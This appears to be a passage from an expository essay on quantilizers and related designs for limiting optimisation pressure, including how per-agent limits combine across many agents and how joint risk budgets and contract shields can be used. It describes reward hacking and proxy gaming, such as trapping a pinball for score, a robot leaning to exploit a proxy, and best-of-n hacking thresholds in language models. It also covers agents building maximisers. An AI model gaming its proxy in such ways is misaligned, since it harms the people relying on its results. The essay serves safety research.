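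The range of the implicit reward determines which strategy gives the best guarantee. If the reward can be very low but has an upper limit, quantilization is best. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, either copying the demonstrators or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If it has neither limit, only copying gives any guarantee.

Unlimited benefits are a problem because they can cancel out losses in the average. Suppose half of all ordinary deals carry a hidden benefit of $1 million and half a hidden loss of $1 million. The demonstrations look harmless on average, but the tenth with the largest savings could all come from the losing half. MIRI's list of the design's weaknesses likewise includes cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

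Carey also shows why a simpler compromise can fail. An agent could maximise a weighted sum of the proxy and the similarity of its behaviour to a human's, as several learning methods do, but it tends to settle on a single action. If there is a continuum of actions, each has a base probability of zero, so the chosen action's hidden harm could be arbitrarily large without affecting the average harm of human behaviour. The quantilizer avoids this by randomising over many actions.

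### Tests of quantilizers

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that random choice could help even without human demonstrations. They studied agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in a shower that short-circuits its sensor. They found that quantilizing may make an agent more robust if states with high reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and illustrated their results with simple experiments. If 300 states appear to have high reward and ten of those are corrupt, a random choice among the 300 picks a corrupt state about 3 per cent of the time, whereas a maximiser may go straight to one. They also proved that no agent can do much better than the worst one without some assumption about the corruption.

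Carey then tested quantilizers that learned from people in three modified games. Each gave the agent a misleading proxy:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive out of a valley to a finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracted a penalty for doing so.

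The imitator learned from all the human games, and each quantilizer learned from only the fraction q with the highest proxy scores. Reinforcement learning agents successfully maximised the proxy directly, but they scored badly on the true reward in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizers beat these maximisers everywhere, but they did not always beat the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which overstates the results in those two games.

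The results also ran against the theory. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the bumper penalty there could only lower the true reward, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Lack of data may be part of the reason. Carey had 3,835 human runs of Hopper, 901 of Mountain Car and 380 of Video Pinball, so the top 1 per cent contained about 38, nine and four runs. A network that learns pinball from four games poorly approximates the quantilizer in the theorem. These are small experiments from 2019 with one agent each, and they are better evidence of how hard it is to learn from few examples than of what a capable quantilizer would do.

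The closest later tests use softened forms of best-of-n sampling in language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, there is at least one "hacking threshold", a point at which selecting harder starts to lower the true reward. It compares ordinary best-of-n with a soft version, which chooses randomly among the n answers but favours high scores, and with Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. In the paper's worked example, Best-of-Poisson multiplies the probability density at the very best answer by λ + 1, where λ is adjustable. Like a quantilizer, it therefore limits the factor by which any answer's probability density can increase, but it doesn't treat all top answers equally.

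*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested such methods with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, drawing up to 512 answers to each question. Its own method, called pessimism, lowers the score of unfamiliar answers. Pessimism held up better against reward hacking than soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson or a related regularised method, and combining it with any of them gave results about as stable as pessimism alone. Randomness alone therefore may not be the best protection for a single model. Like a base distribution, a measure of unfamiliarity discourages the agent from taking actions that people have rarely tried.

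Nobody seems close to deploying a quantilizer as such. *Quantilization*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something one could build. A contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Several quantilizers at once

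The bounds below are derived from the single-agent limit of 1/q and are not published theorems or experimental results. Suppose N quantilizers have the same q and each draws independently from its own base distribution.

If each agent's action has its own separate cost, with base average c, the expected costs add up as they did for the hundred sequential satisficers, and the total is at most

N × c/q

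This is still only 1/q times the expected cost of N human buyers.

Joint costs behave differently. If the agents draw independently, the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the separate probabilities, and each of these can be up to 1/q times its base value. The combination can therefore become up to

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = 1/q<sup>N</sup>

times as likely as it would be if N humans acted independently. The expected joint cost can grow by the same factor. Keeping only the best result of N agents, by contrast, multiplies the largest factor by at most N.

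Suppose three companies make a safety valve that the retailer needs, and a different purchasing agent manages the contract with each. Human buyers end such a contract in 1 per cent of reviews. Ending one saves money, so it ranks in the top tenth of actions for each agent. The retailer can manage with one or two suppliers but can't get valves if it loses all three.

If three human buyers decide independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of ending their contract, the chance of losing all three suppliers is 1 in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ends its contract 10 per cent of the time, so three acting independently lose all three suppliers 1 time in 1,000. A single quantilizer could instead choose the actions for all three contracts together, drawing from the top tenth of combinations. The 1/q limit would then apply to the whole combination, so losing all three would be at most 10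 times as likely as with human buyers, or 1 in 100,000.

| Contracts | Independent human buyers | Separate quantilizers | One quantilizer over joint actions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The single quantilizer has a stricter guarantee but saves less. If savings on each contract are normally distributed and independent, a separate quantilizer with q = 0.1 saves on average 1.75 standard deviations more per contract than a typical human buyer. The single quantilizer saves only about 1.01 standard deviations more than that buyer, because it selects on the total. Its gain per contract is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of contracts, so with a hundred contracts it would be a tenth of a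 separate quantilizer's gain. Using a single quantilizer also requires someone to evaluate combinations of actions, which is hard if the agents belong to different firms.

### When the worst case doesn't happen

The full factor of 1/q<sup>N</sup> applies only if every agent's part in the harmful combination lies entirely in its top fraction. If ending a contract falls below the top tenth for even one of the three agents, that agent never does it, and the joint event can't happen. If decisions to end a contract are equally common at all levels of saving, quantilizing leaves their probability unchanged. With one agent at a factor of ten and two at a factor of one, the combined factor is ten instead of 1,000. The danger is therefore greatest when the proxy rewards every agent for contributing to the same harm.

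A common action can't become ten times as likely if that would take its probability above 1. Suppose human buyers end contracts in 20 per cent of reviews, and these are the most profitable 20 per cent of actions. Quantilizers with q = 0.1 then always end the contract. The chance of losing all three suppliers rises from 0.8 per cent to certainty. That is a factor of only 125, but the outcome is much worse for the retailer, so the factor alone doesn't show how dangerous the group is.

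Many joint harms also require only some of the agents to act. Suppose a hundred agents buy from one supplier, which goes bankrupt if at least five of them leave in the same month. If each human buyer leaves with probability 1 per cent, the chance of bankruptcy is 0.34 per cent. If each quantilizer leaves with probability 10 per cent, the chance is about 98 per cent. The chance rises by a factor of about 285, far less than 10<sup>100</sup>, but this is enough to make bankruptcy almost certain.

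These calculations assume independent random draws. If copies use the same random numbers, the probability that they all end their valve contracts together may rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Designers who copy a quantilizer therefore need to give each copy its own source of randomness.

The comparison with human buyers may also be too favourable to the quantilizers. Real buyers talk to each other, and the third would probably keep the last valve supplier after hearing that the other two had gone. The chance of human buyers losing all three suppliers could then be practically zero. The factor of 1/q<sup>N</sup> compares the quantilizers with humans who never coordinate, so the increase over actual human behaviour has no upper limit.

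### Base distributions from a less crowded world

A quantilizer gets its safety from the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual suggestion is records of human behaviour, but an action that was safe when a few people took it may not be safe when many agents do.

Suppose ten human buyers each place a rush order in 5 per cent of weeks, and the supplier can handle three rush orders a week. The chance of more than three is about 1 in 1,000. If a hundred agents that copy the buyers' behaviour exactly replace them, the chance rises to 74 per cent. These agents are not quantilizing, since each copies the whole base distribution, which means q = 1. The harm comes from using a distribution produced by ten buyers in a world with a hundred agents.

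The guarantee's c has changed. The retailer measured the average cost of a rush order when ten people were buying, so c/q is now calculated from a figure that no longer applies. Carey's condition of adequate demonstration fails for the same reason, since the human buyers couldn't demonstrate restraint towards a crowd of agents that didn't yet exist.

The obvious remedy is to collect a new base distribution from a world that already has many agents, but this requires running those agents first. Starting with a few and adding more while watching for harm would probably be safer than switching all at once. If the new records include the quantilizers' own actions, however, the limits multiply with each generation. If the first generation draws from the top tenth of human actions and each later one from the top tenth of its predecessor's, the second can make an action 100 times as likely as it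 was among humans, and the third 1,000 times. To prevent this, designers would have to keep measuring against the original human data, which becomes less relevant as the market changes.

### Exploitation and systemic failure

Manheim thinks that Taylor's quantilizers, like other satisficers, help against accidental overoptimisation but not against systemic failures. Manheim also thinks that such designs can help stop an agent from exploiting others, but are not an effective defence against agents that exploit it.

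A quantilizer's base distribution covers its own actions, not those of the agents it deals with. If human buyers rarely deceive suppliers, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do so either. But its rule doesn't stop suppliers from exploiting it, and a supplier that knows the rule can prepare for it. Manheim's examples of false evidence include fake reviews and orders that traders place in a market only to cancel them.

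Suppose a quantilizer's base distribution gives equal weight to every offer on a marketplace with 1,000 genuine offers. A fraudster adds a hundred fake offers that promise larger savings than any real one. The top tenth now consists of 110 offers, of which 100 are fake, so the quantilizer picks a fake 91 per cent of the time. This is still within its limit, because the fakes made up 9.1 per cent of the base distribution and have become ten times as likely. The fraudster avoided the limit by changing the base distribution. A distribution based on past human purchases would be harder to change, because the fraudster would have to persuade people to buy.

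The arithmetic supports Manheim's conclusion about systemic failures for large groups, where the bound of 1/q<sup>N</sup> soon becomes too large to be useful, but the conclusion is too sweeping for small groups. Two quantilizers with q = 0.5 can make a joint disaster at most four times as likely as two independent humans would, while a plain satisficer offers no such limit.

### Repeated decisions

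The risk can multiply in the same way when a single agent chooses many times. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent with q = 0.1 makes three separate draws, a harmful sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely, as can a harmful combination of actions by three agents. The agent could instead draw a complete plan from the top tenth of plans. A harmful plan would then be at most ten times as likely, but the agent would select less strongly on each decision.

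Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to such problems in two 2018 posts listed on LessWrong. Kosoy's version, quantilal control, applies to a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The designer supplies a reference policy σ, a complete way of behaving that the designer trusts, instead of a base distribution over actions.

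The extension assumes that each state has a fixed but unknown non-negative penalty, and that the total penalty is the sum of these over time, discounted in the same way as rewards. The designer also assumes that the reference policy has a low average penalty. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst-case result over all penalties consistent with these assumptions.

Let Z<sub>π</sub>(s) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s. The worst penalties all fall on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference policy. The agent therefore maximises

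average reward − η × the largest value of Z<sub>π</sub>(s)/Z<sub>σ</sub>(s)

where η sets the weight of the unknown penalty. If the reference policy leaves a warehouse without stock 1 per cent of the time and the largest ratio is ten, the agent leaves it without stock at most 10 per cent of the time, however many decisions it makes. The limit applies to how often the agent visits each state, so the factors for separate decisions don't multiply. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find such a policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

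This could cover a group of agents if one controller ran them all and the state recorded everything relevant to joint harm. The three valve contracts would need only eight states, since each contract is either active or ended. The state with no contracts left could then have its own penalty. A hundred contracts would need about 10<sup>30</sup> states, so even an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states would be infeasible.

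If each agent instead runs its own quantilal policy and tracks only its own contract, the assumption about costs fails. Losing one contract is harmless while the other two remain but disastrous once they are gone, so a fixed penalty on one agent's state can't represent the cost of losing it. The model's assumption of fixed rules for moving between states also fails, because the other agents change how the environment responds.

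### Whether a quantilizer stays a quantilizer

Armstrong's argument about satisficers that become or build maximisers applies less strongly to quantilizers. Arbital says that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximiser or to build a more powerful optimiser. MIRI explains that maximising may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives delegating to a maximiser a very low probability, the quantilizer will seldom do it, even if it would raise the proxy score.

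This protection depends on the base distribution. If human buyers hire a maximising negotiator in 1 deal out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 1,000 deals. Across a hundred independent agents making one deal each, the chance that at least one hires a maximiser is up to 9.5 per cent. If people come to use such negotiators in 4 per cent of deals, each quantilizer may use one in up to 40 per cent. As delegation to AI agents becomes more common, a base distribution that is updated to reflect current behaviour will offer less protection against it.

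Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization will "tile", or carry over from an agent to the agents it builds. In their view, a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its algorithm when it improves itself or creates a successor. This can be true even if, as Arbital says, a quantilizer rarely builds a maximiser. Suppose 1 ordinary action in 10,000 builds a maximiser and 1 in 10,000 builds a quantilizer, and both rank in the top tenth. The agent then does each with probability 1 in 1,000, so it rarely builds a maximiser but has no preference for building another quantilizer.

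An agent with an ordinary utility function, which gives each outcome a fixed score, has a reason to stop randomising. A random mixture can be the best choice only if every option in it is equally good, so the agent can always do at least as well by picking one option. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a 2023 post, describes a different kind of goal that makes randomising worthwhile.

An infrafunction can be understood as a set of utility functions, and the agent judges a mixture of actions by its expected score under the worst function in the set. For a quantilizer, the set contains every function V whose average distance from the proxy U over the base distribution is at most ε. The agent believes that its proxy is wrong by a limited amount on average, but does not know where the errors are.

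Suppose human buyers choose suppliers A and B equally often, the proxy gives each a score of 10, and ε is 2. If all the error fell on A, A's true score would be 4 lower, because A makes up half of the base distribution. An agent that always chooses A can therefore be sure of only 6. An agent that chooses each supplier half the time loses 2 on average wherever the error falls, so it can be sure of 8. Randomising raises the score the agent can be sure of, so it has no reason to stop.

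The post also derives designs between quantilizing and maximising by measuring the error in other ways. In one, the increase in an action's probability is proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold.

According to its theorem on dynamic consistency, if an agent updates its infrafunction in a particular way as it learns, switching to another goal can't give a better result by the agent's original standard. To make this update, the agent must consider what it would have done in situations that didn't arise. If a possible version of the true utility would have been high in those situations, the agent can worry less about it in the present one. This calculation could be very difficult for a real agent.

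Much also depends on whether ε is realistic. If the true value of plans that build a maximiser is 1,000 points below their proxy score, and ε is 1, such plans can make up at most 1 in 1,000 of the base distribution. A base distribution that favours plans with simple descriptions may not meet that condition, because "build something that maximises the score" is short and works for many tasks. An agent whose base distribution contains many such plans could build maximisers without changing its goal, because it would wrongly believe they were safe.

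The theorem is about one agent in an environment, so it doesn't affect how several agents' limits combine. If the three agents managing the valve contracts remained quantilizers, built no maximisers and drew independently, they would still lose all three suppliers 1 time in 1,000.

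## Limits set for each agent and limits set for the whole system

Three separate quantilizers can lose all three valve suppliers because each one's limit covers only its own contract. Designers have proposed other limits for single agents, such as fixing the result an agent should achieve on average or keeping its behaviour close to a policy they trust. These have much the same problem in groups. The alternative is a joint limit on the combined behaviour of all the agents, which somebody then has to divide among them.

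### Agents that aim for a target

SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target set by the user. An agent with a target of exactly three apples rejects a plan that gets six, which a satisficer told to get at least three would accept, so it has no reason to maximise. The project calls the target an "aspiration", although it doesn't rise and fall with experience as aspiration levels do.

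Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer also had a ceiling on its expected score. What the newer work adds is a procedure for keeping to the target over many steps. The agent first works out the lowest and highest averages it could still reach after each action. If the target lies inside an action's range, the agent can take that action and keep the target. If no range contains it, the agent mixes an action that falls short with one that overshoots, using probabilities that average out to the target. After acting, it places the new target at the same relative position in the range of the state it has reached:

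new target = V<sub>min</sub> + (V<sub>max</sub> − V<sub>min</sub>) × (e − Q<sub>min</sub>)/(Q<sub>max</sub> − Q<sub>min</sub>)

Here e is the old target, the Q values are the ends of the action's range, and the V values are the ends of the new state's range.

In one of the project's examples, an agent can stay at home, walk to a market or take public transport, which arrives before closing time two times out of three. At the market, the agent can buy three apples or six.

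| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the target is three apples and the agent takes the bus, which arrives in time on two thirds of trips. Taking the bus can yield an average of two to four apples, and the target is halfway between these. If the bus arrives in time, the agent can get between three and six apples, so it sets its new target halfway again, at 4.5, and buys three or six with equal probability. The higher target makes up for the trips when the bus is late and the agent gets none, so the average over all trips is ⅔ × 4.5 = 3.

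*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, a user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The paper proves that the expected totals fall within the requested region if the agent's model of the world is correct and the request is feasible. An agent that starts as a satisficer, with a lower bound but no effective upper bound, can acquire an effective upper bound because the procedure sometimes shrinks the target region as the agent moves from one step to the next.

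An agent can meet a target on average while producing terrible outcomes. In SatisfIA's example, an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by average temperature, could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the right average. Many different policies usually meet a target, so designers can favour cautious ones, but simple rules for doing so can fail. In a test case, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest up to six a day. One simple rule for avoiding extreme actions made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. Another made it do nothing for four days and then rush at the end.

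Neither SatisfIA nor Dima and colleagues report a test with more than one such agent. Some of the guarantee still holds with many agents, because expected values add up whether or not the agents act independently. If 25 fishing boats each aim for an average of 4 tonnes a year, together they take an average of 100 tonnes a year, the most the stock can renew. Under the plain threshold rule, 100 tonnes was only the minimum that would satisfy them all. But aiming for an average doesn't limit the catch in any single year. If all the boats catch nothing in half the years and 8 tonnes each in the other half, they meet their target but take 200 tonnes in each year they catch fish.

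The guarantee also holds only if the agent's model is correct, and other agents can make it wrong. If so many agents take the bus that it arrives in time only once in three trips, each gets 1.5 apples on average instead of three. SatisfIA treats other agents as part of the environment, which works if the agent can predict them, but that is difficult when they are also adjusting to it. Delegation is also unsolved. The project acknowledges that its agents might need a further rule against causing others to maximise, but leaves that outside its scope.

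### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer can also let an agent pursue its proxy but charge it for departing from a trusted way of behaving. Language-model developers often do this when they train a model with rewards, to keep it near the model they started from. In one version, the agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × expected proxy score − KL(P‖P<sub>0</sub>)

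where P<sub>0</sub> is the reference distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same average measure of distance that researchers use for best-of-n sampling. The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. At zero the agent copies the reference, and as λ grows it approaches a maximiser. The solution multiplies each option's reference probability by e<sup>λ × score</sup> and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

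Suppose half of ordinary deals score 0 on the proxy and are worth nothing to the retailer, and nearly all the rest score 1 and are worth 1. One deal in 10,000 scores 2 but brings in untested goods and is worth −100.

| λ | Chance of untested goods | Average value to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 2.9% | −1.9 |
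| 10 | 82% | −81 |

Moderate optimisation pressure gives better results than either none or a lot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare an agent with two baselines. The first is the best policy that can be chosen without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes. It is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second is a very capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants, which can do far more damage. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two baselines.

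Their first theorem concerns full optimisation. A fully capable agent can stay above the safety threshold only if its objective carries enough information about the designer's wishes, which is at least

D/a bits

The number a is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If a is one in a million and D is 4, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the amount needed in practice to be prohibitive. In their example of a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the others. They relax this assumption by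 grouping similar outcomes, but how worrying the result is for real systems still depends on rough estimates of a and D.

Another of their theorems, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns the penalised agent. It holds that, for any limit on the information an objective can carry, however low, some objective within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, gives a better result than the harmless baseline. The theorem requires only that some of the policies that look equally good to an ignorant designer may be better than others. Where full optimisation would be catastrophic, the right amount of constraint therefore gives a better result than either extreme. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable objective and λ exist. A designer who already has an imperfect objective can't use the theorem to find the right λ or to learn whether that objective is suitable.

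### An unknown breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find the right amount of pressure in advance. They write the error in a proxy as

ξ = M − G

where M is the proxy score and G is how well the result serves the developer's real goal. Mathematical work they draw on suggests that the effect of strong optimisation depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in ξ or in G. If very large errors are rare compared with very good results, a high score usually indicates a good result and optimisation stays useful. If very large errors are more common, the options with the highest scores are mostly those with the largest errors, and pushing harder can make results worse. To find out which case applies, a developer would need to know how G behaves at its extremes, but developers use a proxy because they can't write G down.

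If one ordinary deal in 1,000 brings untested goods, instead of one in 10,000, a λ of 2 no longer gives the best result in the table. It gives an average value of −0.42, compared with 0.40 for copying human buyers. A retailer that has never seen a shipment of untested goods can't tell from its own records which rate applies.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation with a safety margin, for example by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. They argue, but don't prove, that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The difficulty they describe also affects their remedy, because developers who don't know where the breaking point is can't tell how large a margin they need. A very large margin is safer but gives up more of the benefit of optimisation.

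Their argument and Goldilocks' Law are compatible, because a good setting can exist even if nobody knows what it is. Together they are a reason to start with little pressure and increase it slowly while watching for harm, as long as the harm shows up in time and can be undone.

### The same limits with N agents

Both arguments concern a single system, but the breaking point can change when there are several. If a supplier goes bankrupt only when at least five of its hundred buyers leave in the same month, tests on one buyer's agent would never reveal a breaking point.

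Limiting how far each agent can diverge from human behaviour doesn't solve this. Raising an agent's chance of leaving from 1 to 10 per cent is a divergence of only 0.14 nats. If all hundred agents make this change and act independently, bankruptcy becomes almost certain, as it did with the quantilizers. Divergences add up for independent agents, so the group diverges by about 14 nats from a hundred independent human buyers. If the designer had instead allowed 0.14 nats for the whole group, the chance of bankruptcy could not have exceeded about 7 per cent.

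Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, give an experimental example of a guarantee that fails in this way, although their agents are maximisers. A standard rule lets a single agent combine a library of trained policies to pursue a new goal, and guarantees that the agent will do at least as well as the best policy in the library. Zhao and Li proved that if each member of a team applies the rule separately, the team can do worse than with any policy in the library. Each agent estimated the value of its policies while its teammates were following their old ones, so the estimates become wrong when the teammates change policies too.

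The experiment had two agents collect resources on a five-by-five grid, and varied the chance that they would collide when they moved to the same cell.

| Chance of collision | Each agent chooses separately | Team switches together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 |
| 0.25 | 29.96 | 31.36 |
| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 |
| 0.75 | 13.67 | 31.15 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 |

The figures are average team returns over 40 steps. Letting each agent choose separately worked better than switching the whole team together when collisions were impossible, but far worse when they were certain. In another task, where the agents wanted resources in different places, separate choice worked well at every setting. Switching the whole team together was safe throughout, but it lost about a fifth of the return in the first task when collisions were impossible, and about two-fifths in the task with separate resources.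 It also can't work for a team whose members need different goals. Zhao and Li trained another system to coordinate the choices, which came close to the better of the two simple methods at both ends of the table (38.44 and 31.18).

### Dividing a risk budget

The simplest joint limit divides the total risk that the owner will accept among the agents. It relies on the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If a retailer with 20 agents accepts a total risk of 1 per cent, it can allow each agent a 0.05 per cent chance of failure.

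| How failures are related | Chance that at least one of 20 agents fails |
|---|---|
| All agents fail together | 0.05% |
| Failures are independent | 0.995% |
| No two agents ever fail together | 1% |

The total risk stays within 1 per cent in every row, so the retailer doesn't need to know how the failures are correlated. If it had allowed each agent a 1 per cent risk instead, the total risk would have been 18 per cent if failures were independent.

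Some harms occur without any single agent failing, but a budget can cover these too if the owner first divides up the shared resource. Suppose a supplier can fill 20 orders a week, and each of the 20 agents may place one. If each agent has at most a 0.05 per cent chance of exceeding its share in a given week, the supplier gets more than 20 orders in at most 1 per cent of weeks. This would also work for the five agents in Manheim's second model, which cannot see one another's variables, because somebody who knows that the system breaks above 100 can give each agent a limit of 20.

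The union bound doesn't require independence, but each agent's 0.05 per cent has to be its actual chance of failure with the other agents present. An agent that meets the limit when tested alone may fail much more often in a crowded market. Smaller shares also take more tests to check. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 tests without a failure. For 0.05 per cent, the evaluator needs about 6,000 for each kind of agent.

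An equal split is rarely the best one. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives a method for dividing the budget unevenly among agents that work one after another, such as one that retrieves data and another that plots it. Each agent has a loss, for example how close a drone comes to an obstacle, and the chain's loss is the largest of these. The method searches for the chain of agents and the division of the budget with the lowest loss level that is exceeded no more often than the budget allows. It divides the budget into small units and builds up the best division one agent at a time, so it doesn't have to try every possible chain.

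Shabadi and Alur tested it on agents trained by reinforcement learning to navigate rooms, move objects with a robot arm and carry boxes. It chose the same chain as an exhaustive search in every benchmark, and its risk estimates were always within a couple of percentage points. In one task with eight agents and a total budget of 10 per cent, it allotted them 1.6, 0, 1.0, 2.3, 1.9, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.4 per cent. The estimates remained accurate when Shabadi and Alur extended the chain from eight agents to 40, with losses drawn independently.

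In a separate simulation with correlated losses, the estimates were reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but became unreliable when losses were perfectly correlated. Apart from sampling error, this makes the method too cautious rather than unsafe, because the union bound can only overstate the total risk. A more important limit for markets and fisheries is that the method tracks the worst loss in a chain. Thirty boats can each have a small loss and still take too many fish together, unless someone has already divided the total limit into a share for each boat.

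### Certifying every permitted combination

Fixed shares can be wasteful. Suppose two purchasing agents can each place a rush order, and the supplier can handle one but not two. If each agent may do only what is safe whatever the other does, neither can ever place a rush order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an example of this form to introduce a more flexible joint limit.

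Their method gives each agent a shield, which is software that blocks forbidden actions before the agent can take them. A contract assigns every agent a promise, written as a formula about what must hold over time. If the second agent promises never to place a rush order, the first agent's shield can allow it to do so. Each agent relies on the other agents' promises, which sounds circular, so the method checks the whole contract at once:

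- The promises together must imply the safety rule for the whole system.
- In every state the agents could reach, each must have at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions must lead to another state where this is still true.

For the second check, the software begins with all possible states and removes those where a promise is already broken or no suitable set of actions exists. This can leave other states without a safe way forward, so it removes those too, and continues until no more need removing. If the starting state remains, the software certifies the contract. Adalat and colleagues proved that the agents then can't break the safety rule, whatever permitted actions they choose. The agents don't have to communicate while they act, as long as each can work out its own list of permitted actions from what it observes.

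In Pressure Plate, one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back. Ordinary separate shields keep the runner out of the doorways because a door-holder might walk away. If a contract commits the holders to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

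Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms across the six environments. In three of them, including Pressure Plate and a robot warehouse, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. Where ordinary shields did work, agents earned more reward with contracts and came close to the result of a shielded system that controlled all agents centrally. In the largest cases, the software searched up to 12,001 possible contracts and certified up to 390 of them. The agents then learned which certified contract gave the best reward, switching contracts only between episodes.

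This is a much stronger guarantee than any per-agent limit provides, but it requires a complete and accurate list of what can happen after each action. The software must also track whether each promise still holds, and the number of states to check multiplies with every agent. Even if each promise needs only two states, 20 agents multiply the total by about a million. The default warehouse task has two robots, and Pressure Plate has three agents.

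The shields also do not reduce optimisation pressure, since the agents in these experiments still learned to maximise their reward within the permitted actions. A certified contract could keep purchasing agents from overloading a supplier, but the agents would still look for the largest saving and could find suppliers who skip their safety tests, unless the safety rule covers that too. Thresholds and joint limits therefore cannot replace each other, because a threshold, where it works, can reduce harms that nobody has listed, while a joint limit can exclude a listed harm even if every agent is a maximiser.

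### What joint limits need

Dividing a limit into shares works only for the number of agents it was divided among. If a retailer gives 20 agents a 0.05 per cent risk each and then starts five more copies with the same allowance, the total risk rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent. The retailer could instead fix the total number of permits. With 100 permits for 100 orders, the limit stays the same whether 20 agents use them or 2,000, and a new copy gets nothing unless another agent gives up its share. An owner could likewise set one budget for all its chains of delegation, so that starting another chain doesn't increase the total.

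Setting a joint limit also requires knowing how the agents' actions combine to cause harm, and at what point. Canada set total catch limits for northern cod off Newfoundland from the 1970s, but for much of the 1980s its scientists overestimated the stock, partly because trawlers could still find dense shoals as cod became scarcer. The quotas therefore divided up a total that was too high, and the government had to close the fishery in 1992. Joint limits, too, depend on finding the breaking point, which Maier and colleagues think nobody can locate. But some joint harms are much easier to measure than human values are; a supplier, for example, usually knows how many orders it can fill.

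Finally, a joint limit needs someone with the power to enforce it and reliable records of what each agent has done. Power plant emissions are well suited to such a limit. When the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, it required plants to hold an allowance for every ton they emitted and to monitor emissions continuously. By 2007 the total had fallen below the final cap, three years before that cap took effect, though cheaper low-sulphur coal also helped. When records are weaker, a quota encourages the same gaming as any other cutoff.

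A retailer can enforce a joint limit on its own agents if all their orders pass through its software. It can't control the agents of other firms that buy from the same supplier, and competition law may restrict what the firms can agree among themselves. The supplier can sometimes enforce the limit instead. If it can fill 20 orders a week, it can refuse the twenty-first without knowing how many agents exist or how they choose. This keeps orders within the supplier's capacity, but if the supplier attracts orders by skipping safety tests to save money, it has no reason to refuse them.
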